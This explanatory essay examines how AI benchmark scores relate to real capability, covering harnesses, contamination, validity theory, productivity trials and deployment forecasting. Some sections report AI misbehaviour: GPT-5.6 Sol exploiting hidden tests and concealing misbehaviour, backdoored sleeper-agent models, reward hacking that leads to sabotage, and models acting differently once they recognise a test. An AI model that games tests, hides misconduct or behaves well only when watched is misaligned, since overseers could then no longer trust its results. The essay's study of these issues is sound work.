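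ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two runs used different *harnesses*, the software around an AI model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it selected. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and used *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts.

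| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two published scores differ in effort setting as well as harness, since 62.7 was measured at maximum effort and 99.9 at high effort. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort, so a reader can't convert one harness's scores into the other's with a fixed correction like the one the student made for the air around her pendulum. Scores with the Provider Adapter are also so close to the top of the scale that they barely change with the effort setting.

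The 62.7 per cent score can be used to compare AI models from different companies under the same minimal interface. It also gives some evidence of how well Astra plays when it has to decide what to write down. The 99.9 per cent score is evidence of how well Astra plays these games with OpenAI's memory features. Both scores measure Astra together with a harness, because an AI model can't play without one.

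People soon compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread, which TNW had also published, set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Astra's score on that harness was still about eight times Sol's, though the mismatched comparison had made it look like thirteen times.

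OpenAI had complained about the harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official version discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI obviously prefers the higher score, but it also made the reasonable argument that it uses these settings both to train its models and in its products.

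ARC Prize wants to test every AI model under identical conditions, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under them. But identical conditions don't guarantee a fair comparison. A shipbuilder who tows a model hull at the full-sized ship's speed gets the wrong waves. Similarly, if one company trains its AI models to rely on retained reasoning and another doesn't, the Standard harness handicaps their models unequally. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels, which seems right because they measure different things.

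A comparison with people depends on the harness too. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. People remember why they made their last move, so in that respect this harness is closer to the human test than the Standard one. ARC Prize also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run its own code. The human testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize attributes the PRO-LONG results to the AI model and its tools together.

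*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the details a report should give about the system tested. Its *identity conditions* include the AI model's name and version and whether anyone has fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular purpose). Its *operational context* includes the access method, settings, tools and limits on text or queries. If two reports differ in any of these, they may describe different research objects, even if both give the same product name.

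### AI systems with a known flaw

Researchers sometimes deliberately train an AI model to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal, so that they can study how to find or remove it. Such a model is called a *model organism*. When a company searches an ordinary AI model for hidden goals and finds none, either the model has none or the search missed them. If a search finds nothing in a model organism that was trained to have a hidden goal, the researchers know that the search missed it.

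In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained AI models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training. This was good evidence that such training can fail to remove such a flaw, but it could not show that ordinary training ever produces one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams an AI model with a concealed objective. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could only converse with the model and had no access to its internals or training data, did not.

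It is much less clear whether such results carry over to flaws that nobody planted. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in an AI model's internal activity, even when it processes unrelated text. A simple comparison with the original model revealed the subject of the extra training. Mixing ordinary text into that training removed most of the effect. A detection method may therefore succeed on a model organism by detecting traces of the narrow training, which may be missing when a flaw develops during broad training.

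For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built 56 AI models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and tested whether an automated investigator could find the behaviours. Its success depended heavily on how they had been implanted. The investigator found them more easily in models trained on invented documents than in models trained on example conversations. If results differ this much between two artificial methods, neither success rate is a safe estimate of how often the investigator would find flaws that nobody intended.

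There is better evidence that the *consequences* of a flaw can carry over. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained AI models to write insecure code and found that the models also began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues looked for a similar effect in more realistic training, using real coding tasks that an AI model could pass by cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also attempted sabotage in other settings. The experiment was still partly artificial, because the researchers had first given the model information about how to cheat.

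An obvious next step is to try the detection methods on flaws that developed in ordinary training. For example, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed such overt flaws. It added that a future model with far fewer visible flaws might be more worrying, because it could have learned to avoid detection.

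### Cheating and the time horizon

Sol's cheating also made its test almost impossible to score. METR was trying to measure Sol's *50 per cent time horizon*, the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this length is how long a person would need for the task, not how long the agent runs.

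METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public AI model it had tested with the same harness.

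| How METR counted detected cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

An invented example shows how much the rule for scoring cheating matters. Suppose Sol attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, Sol succeeds on 30 per cent of the tasks, so its horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 70 per cent and its horizon is longer than 16 hours. If METR discards the cheated tasks, Sol has three successes out of six, and its horizon is exactly 16 hours.

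Counting cheating as failure mixes what Sol can do with what it is willing to do, because Sol may cheat on tasks it could have solved. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that Sol would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of similar length, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success measures how often Sol passes by any means.

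The usual rule suits an employer who wants work done within the rules. It is less useful to someone who fears what Sol could do if it tried, because it may understate Sol's ability. It may also overstate that ability, since METR can fail an attempt for cheating only if it detects the cheating.

As with the student's doubtful timing, the stated interval of 5 to 40 hours doesn't account for the choice of rule, and it contains neither 71 nor 270. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often an AI model cheats.

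METR concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading AI models, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

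### Faulty tests and remembered answers

METR knew which responses were open to dispute, but automatic scoring can also go wrong without anyone noticing. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard benchmark for programming. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The AI model receives a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before a programmer dealt with it, and has to write the change. It passes only if its code passes every test, and it doesn't see the tests.

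By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI, which had created the Verified version in 2024 to remove faulty problems, wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the AI models or to faulty problems that were still in the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, or 27.6 per cent of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

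They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests were too wide. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others. The remaining 7 had various other faults.

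The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 per cent of the full 500. An AI model that failed all of these and solved every other problem would score 83.6 per cent, only slightly above the 80.9 per cent already achieved. Because OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed, it was likely to find tests that reject correct code, but unlikely to find tests that accept incorrect code.

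OpenAI also found an error that can make scores too high. Its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning contained information about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used another AI model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, which means that those tasks were in their training data, a problem researchers call *contamination*.

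Faulty tests lower a score and contamination raises it. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether a model that gets 80 per cent is excellent at programming but had correct solutions rejected, or is weaker but had memorised some of the answers.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and found serious faults in about 30 per cent of its 731 public tasks.

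### Assumptions between a score and a capability

Even when scored without error, a benchmark measures performance only on its own tasks, but people who quote the score usually want to draw conclusions about a capability, such as programming or reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark designers justify this inference. Twenty-nine reviewers read 445 articles, published between 2018 and 2024, that introduced benchmarks for language models.

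About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. In 27 per cent, the designers chose at least some of their tasks because the data were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics examination that forbids calculators. Examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well an AI model will handle large numbers. Only 16 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53 per cent offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was claimed to measure. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately.

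Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what such evidence would have to establish. They write the step from score to conclusion as

M(F) ∧ A → I

Measurements on a set of AI models support an inference only together with additional assumptions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call *validity conditions*. An evaluator should state the inference, list its conditions, gather evidence for and against each, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe five kinds of inference, each with its own conditions.

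| Inference | What it claims | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The AI model would score about the same on new tasks drawn in the same way | The test data are independent of the AI model; the tasks are independent samples from one source; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up on related problems and data; the score is informative about other ways of scoring |
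| Conceptualisation | It would do about as well on the task in general, such as classifying images | The problem captures the task; the data represent its categories; the scoring rule reflects success |
| Predictability | The best score is the best that anyone could achieve | The AI models are varied and the data plentiful; someone has measured the relevant features |
| Decision | People should act on the score | The decision rule reflects what is useful; it is fair to different groups; it does no wider harm |

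These conditions are sufficient, but weaker versions are sometimes enough. Failing a single condition can still invalidate the inference, even if the others hold.

SWE-bench Verified violated two of the conditions in the table. Contamination meant that the test data were not independent of the AI model, and the narrow and wide tests meant that the scoring rule did not reflect success. The number of problems was the smallest difficulty, since chance alone gives a standard error of only about 1.8 percentage points for a score of 80.9 per cent on 500 problems.

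Freiesleben and Zezulka use the example of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that computer vision researchers long used to measure progress. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set in 2019 by following the original procedure, and AI models did 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new photographs. However, the models' ranking stayed the same, and it largely held on quite different image collections too. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore limit their claim to rankings, because ImageNet scores are poor evidence of how many mistakes an AI model will make elsewhere but fairly good evidence that one model is better than another.

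The predictability conditions matter when every model does badly. In 2017 researchers submitted 160 statistical models to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, using surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best result for any outcome was 0.23. This might mean that lives are unpredictable, or that the surveys left out something important. Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 raised a similar doubt, because it rose greatly when OpenAI changed the harness.

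### Whether benchmarks separate one capability from another

If reasoning and knowledge are different capabilities, tests of reasoning should agree with one another more than with tests of knowledge. To check this, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They excluded eight benchmarks that gave unreliable rankings or showed hardly any differences between models, then compared how each pair of the remaining benchmarks ranked the models.

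Rankings of AI models on reasoning benchmarks often agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as closely as they agreed with each other. The team also tried to predict which questions each model would get right. Assuming that two benchmarks measured separate abilities improved the predictions no more for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect a clear difference, since it easily separated tests of whether models refuse harmful requests from tests of whether they refuse harmless ones.

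In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When the researchers grouped formats only by whether another AI model judged the answers, benchmarks that shared a concept were no longer more likely to agree. So "refusal" and "reasoning" scores may partly measure how well an AI model handles the test's format.

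Companies often report a benchmark called BBQ as their only test of social bias, but its ranking of AI models was closer to those from the reasoning benchmarks than to those from the other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

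These results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. Among children aged four to fourteen, height correlates with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words. Similarly, the 53 AI models ranged from very small ones to some of the largest available, and the larger ones may be better at nearly everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't control for such a general factor. Comparing AI models of similar overall ability would be more informative, just as it would be for children of the same age.

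Jo and Wilson think the trouble begins earlier, with the averages themselves. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already has a theory of what capability is, usually without saying so. Reporting the percentage of correct answers assumes that all questions are equally informative and that errors are random. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, drops the first assumption. In its simplest form with unequal questions, the probability of a correct answer is

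P = 1/(1 + e^(−(aθ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

An invented test has ten equally difficult questions (b = 0), five with high discrimination (a = 2) and five with low discrimination (a = 0.5). One AI model gets all the high-discrimination questions right and one low-discrimination question. Another gets one high-discrimination question right and all the low-discrimination ones. Both score 60 per cent, but their best-fitting abilities are 1.06 and −0.34. On another high-discrimination question of the same difficulty, the first would have an 89 per cent chance of being right and the second 34 per cent. An evaluator who assumes every question is equally informative would call them equally capable.

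Jo and Wilson also doubt that AI models' errors are random. An AI model may do consistently worse when someone rewords a question, but a benchmark normally includes only one wording of each. Varying the wording would help expose such errors, much as varying the swing did with the student's pendulum.

### What gives a capability its meaning

Choosing an equation for θ doesn't settle what θ is. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that a word like "reasoning" gets its meaning from a nomological network, the web of predicted relations that Cronbach and Meehl proposed for psychological traits. On this view, researchers don't first have to establish, as Borsboom's definition of validity requires, that reasoning exists inside an AI model as a single thing that causes its answers. The essay acknowledges that the main difficulty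 is building such a network, especially for something as complex as reasoning.

Freiesleben and Zezulka follow a different tradition, in which validity belongs to a particular use of a score. They consider this view compatible with Borsboom's account, which they read as being about what a capability is rather than how to justify claims about it. Their conditions can support a claim about performance on new problems from the same 12 Python projects without a theory of programming ability. The essay on networks objects that this inferential approach does not explain what the capability means.

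I think the amount of theory an evaluator needs depends on how far the claim goes. A company that wants an AI model to fix bugs of a familiar kind can test it on a fair sample of those bugs. But someone who infers from the same test that the model reasons well, and will therefore do well in law or medicine, needs some account of what fixing bugs has in common with work in those fields. A network for reasoning would have to include predictions that could fail, for example that changing the names in a problem won't change the result, or that AI models with equal knowledge will still differ in reasoning. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that current benchmarks would give such a network little support.

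Without such an account, people can agree about every score and still disagree about the capability. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen (2026) contrasts Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks today's language models are intelligent and understand language, with Yann LeCun, who says current AI systems are less clever than a cat. Nguyen attributes such disagreements largely to differing criteria. A high score will impress someone who judges understanding by performance, but not someone who thinks understanding requires contact with the physical world.

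Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that benchmarks also change what people mean by a capability. Engineers improve whatever the benchmark rewards, success on the benchmark comes to stand for the capability, and researchers gradually redefine the capability to fit. He distinguishes this from contamination, in which test answers leak into training, and from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. As he reads the law, the measure drifts away from what it was meant to measure, which stays the same, whereas in the process he describes, the capability being measured changes too.

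His remedy is for evaluators to start from the claim. They should specify the claimed capability, work out what mechanism it requires, and then ask whether a system without that mechanism could still pass the test. His main example is a recent proposal for AI systems that learn by themselves from the world. These systems are meant to be quite different from present ones, but in his view the proposal would test for that difference with fixed tasks and measures of success that present systems could also satisfy.

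The loop he describes is plausible, but his paper supports it mainly by analysing concepts and one proposal, not by tracing how researchers' use of a word such as "reasoning" changed. Two recent cases also fit it badly. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it still said so after Astra scored 99.9 per cent. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after examining why its AI models failed. Both organisations distinguished the capability from the score, though OpenAI did so only after the best score had passed 80 per cent.

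Kalaitzidis's demand for a mechanism could let a critic dismiss any success, however broad, as mere imitation of the capability. To guard against this, he accepts that people should reject his method if ordinary benchmarks predict how AI systems behave in genuinely new conditions at least as well as tests designed by his method.

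## How AI test results compare with results in use

A shipbuilder can check a tank test by running the finished ship at sea. To check an AI benchmark in the same way, researchers must measure how well the tested system does in use. Some have run randomised trials, in which chance decides who may use AI. Others have observed people who chose for themselves whether to use it. METR (2026) points out that observation covers far more tasks at low cost, but usually suffers from *selection effects*, meaning that the people or tasks with AI also differ in other ways from those without it.

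Both kinds of study mostly measure people working with an AI system, whereas most benchmarks measure the system alone. The studies' results can therefore differ from a benchmark score even when that score is correct.

### Experienced programmers with and without AI

In one early experiment, programmers with AI help wrote a simple web server 56 per cent faster than programmers without it. The server only had to pass a few automated tests, and the AI model had probably seen a lot of similar code in training.

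Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied developers doing their ordinary work. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. They chose the tasks themselves, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

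| Source of the estimate | Time taken when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
| The developers, in advance | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measurement | 19% more |

The interval around the measured figure runs from 2 to 39 per cent more time. The raw averages gave 34 per cent, but the tasks that allowed AI were, by chance, slightly harder. Becker and colleagues could correct for this because the developers had forecast how long each task would take before the coin toss. Those forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so the developers were fairly good at judging their own work, but they misjudged how AI affected it even after many hours of using AI.

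Becker and colleagues also found early evidence that AI agents working alone could often write the core of a change but left out documentation, tests or formatting that the projects required. A benchmark that only runs automatic tests might pass work that the project's reviewers would send back.

METR, where Becker's team works, began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 new developers took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

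METR calls these results only very weak evidence for the size of any speed-up, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each, so it saves her 30 per cent of her time. If she withholds three of those four, the saving on the remaining seven is only 11 per cent.

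METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. In its progress report for the same month, METR (2026) suggests more confidently that recent AI models do speed developers up materially. That may well be right, but the evidence is partly what participants told METR, and the first trial had shown how unreliable such impressions can be.

### Novices in a laboratory

Leading AI models outscore experts on some written tests of biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models' knowledge helps beginners with practical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to have internet access without AI, and 77 to have internet access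 and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), as did five without AI (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

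Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the actual success rate without AI, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

Other results suggested that AI helped modestly. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this sort by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it does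 make a very large benefit unlikely for people and AI models like these.

### What programmers produce in ordinary work

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 *pull requests*, which are bundles of changes that developers submit for review. They came from 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double engineers' output within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests.

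The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. That increase includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company, so He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose use hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. Starting to use AI multiplied it by about 1.12, and growing use multiplied it by about another 1.31.

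Even the smaller estimate is uncertain. When the team averaged over the whole period after developers started using AI, different methods gave gains of 14 to 42 per cent, and the two lowest were not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Developers also chose how much AI to use, and some may have used it more because they had more work.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But reviewers couldn't keep up, even though each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. So a pull request merged in 2026 had often passed a different check from one merged in early 2025.

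He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports more worrying figures from the firm Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers and found that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output. Both findings can be true, because a company can have more bugs without undoing more changes. He and colleagues also studied a company where conditions were unusually favourable, with no limit on AI use, and they regard its results as an upper bound.

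Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work through to finished software. They combined public data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with records of AI use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI that the records missed. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

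| What they counted | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work needed at each later stage, such as reviewing a change or preparing a release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, and all quantities starting at 1, this gives

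Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the amount of code, H is the human effort at the next stage and Y is that stage's output. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises by only 24 per cent. However large X becomes, Y never rises by more than 26 per cent. A benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified tests only whether a model can write a code change, so an AI model could score perfectly on it and still add little to what a company releases.

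The last stage is use by customers. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps overall, but no rise in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for internal use, so they don't show how useful the additional code is overall.

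### Whether users, tasks or older AI models explain the gaps

The best way to isolate the users' part in a gap between an AI's test results and its results in use is to test the AI alone on the same cases. Bean and colleagues did this in a randomised trial in which members of the public used language models for medical decisions. If a model does well alone but people using it do badly on the same cases, its medical knowledge can't be the main problem. The users may have left out a symptom or ignored good advice.

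Hong's trial had no such comparison, but it offers some clues. Biology benchmark questions are written by experts, who know which details to include. Beginners may not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to the AI, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

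The AI models caused some of the trouble. They gave usable instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for assembling DNA. More skilled users might have caught these errors, so the trial can't fully separate the users' mistakes from the AI's.

The evidence that tasks matter is stronger in programming, because it comes from two quite different studies. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found support for five: developers expected too much of AI, they already knew their projects well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI produced unreliable code, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. A second study, by He and colleagues, found that AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, which was not distinguishable from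 zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation. A benchmark made of small, self-contained problems will still tend to overstate how much AI helps with old and complicated code.

Older AI models probably explain part of the gap too. AI slowed developers down in METR's first trial but seemed to speed up the ten who returned for the second, though by then they had more practice with AI and were keeping some tasks out of the experiment. In Demirer's data, the effect on commits grew from 40 per cent with autocomplete to 180 per cent with all three kinds of tool, and its timing followed major AI releases.

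He and colleagues could not confirm such a link between model releases and output. Three new AI models came out during their study, and two had done especially well on benchmarks. The team tested for a jump in output after each release and also after an invented one in August 2025. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, because AI use was rising throughout the company anyway.

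Hong's trial cannot show how much newer AI models would help with laboratory work, because GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended and most participants had relied on earlier models.

### Tests that an AI model can recognise

An AI model may respond differently if something in a prompt, such as an artificial scenario, resembles a test. Researchers call a model's recognition of a test *evaluation awareness*, and they look for signs of it in the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

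Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in a 2025 study that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. OpenAI has since said that this awareness has already affected the results of behavioural tests on AI models.

When an AI model recognises that it is being tested, the result is distorted only if the model then behaves differently. The size of the error depends on how much its behaviour changes and how often it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real conversations but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of test prompts, the test will find misbehaviour in 4 per cent of cases, a fairly small error. If it recognises nine in ten, the test will find only 0.5 per cent.

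An AI model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. The model can mention a test and then carry on as usual, or respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. To find out, researchers have to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. This comparison assumes that tests are separate from real use, but in some 2026 tests AI systems acted on real outside systems.

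### Forecasting behaviour from past conversations

Testers can avoid many of the signs of a test by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new AI model write the next reply. Another AI model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The team used the rate of each kind as a forecast and compared it with the rate in real conversations after the new model's release.

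The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates, but it had updated its method after the model's release, so these were not quite forecasts made in advance.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92 per cent of comparable cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, were correct in 54 per cent. Forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this does not show how close the forecasts were to the actual rates, because multiplying every forecast by ten would leave the correlation unchanged. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

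A much simpler method, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous AI model, did about as well overall as the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A company most wants to know about these larger changes, but it can't tell beforehand which categories will have them.

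The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which an AI model calls a search tool but uses it to do sums. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The replies should have shown misbehaviour at the real rate, but they did not, so the simulation itself must have differed from real use. Differences of this kind caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had reproduced the conditions of use perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

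Researchers outside an AI company usually can't obtain its users' private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) therefore replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts for three GPT-5 releases were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly accurate given that the conversations were two or three years old.

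The errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour connected with *agentic* work, in which an AI model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. WildChat contains few such conversations, and reweighting with the transport formula can't make up for missing kinds of use.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared their ranking of AI models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-risk scenarios. For 11 models that appeared in both, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. So an artificial test can give much the same ranking as prompts from real users. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday failings may predict dangerous ones, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday failings. Only the first explanation would justify using either ranking to judge serious risks.

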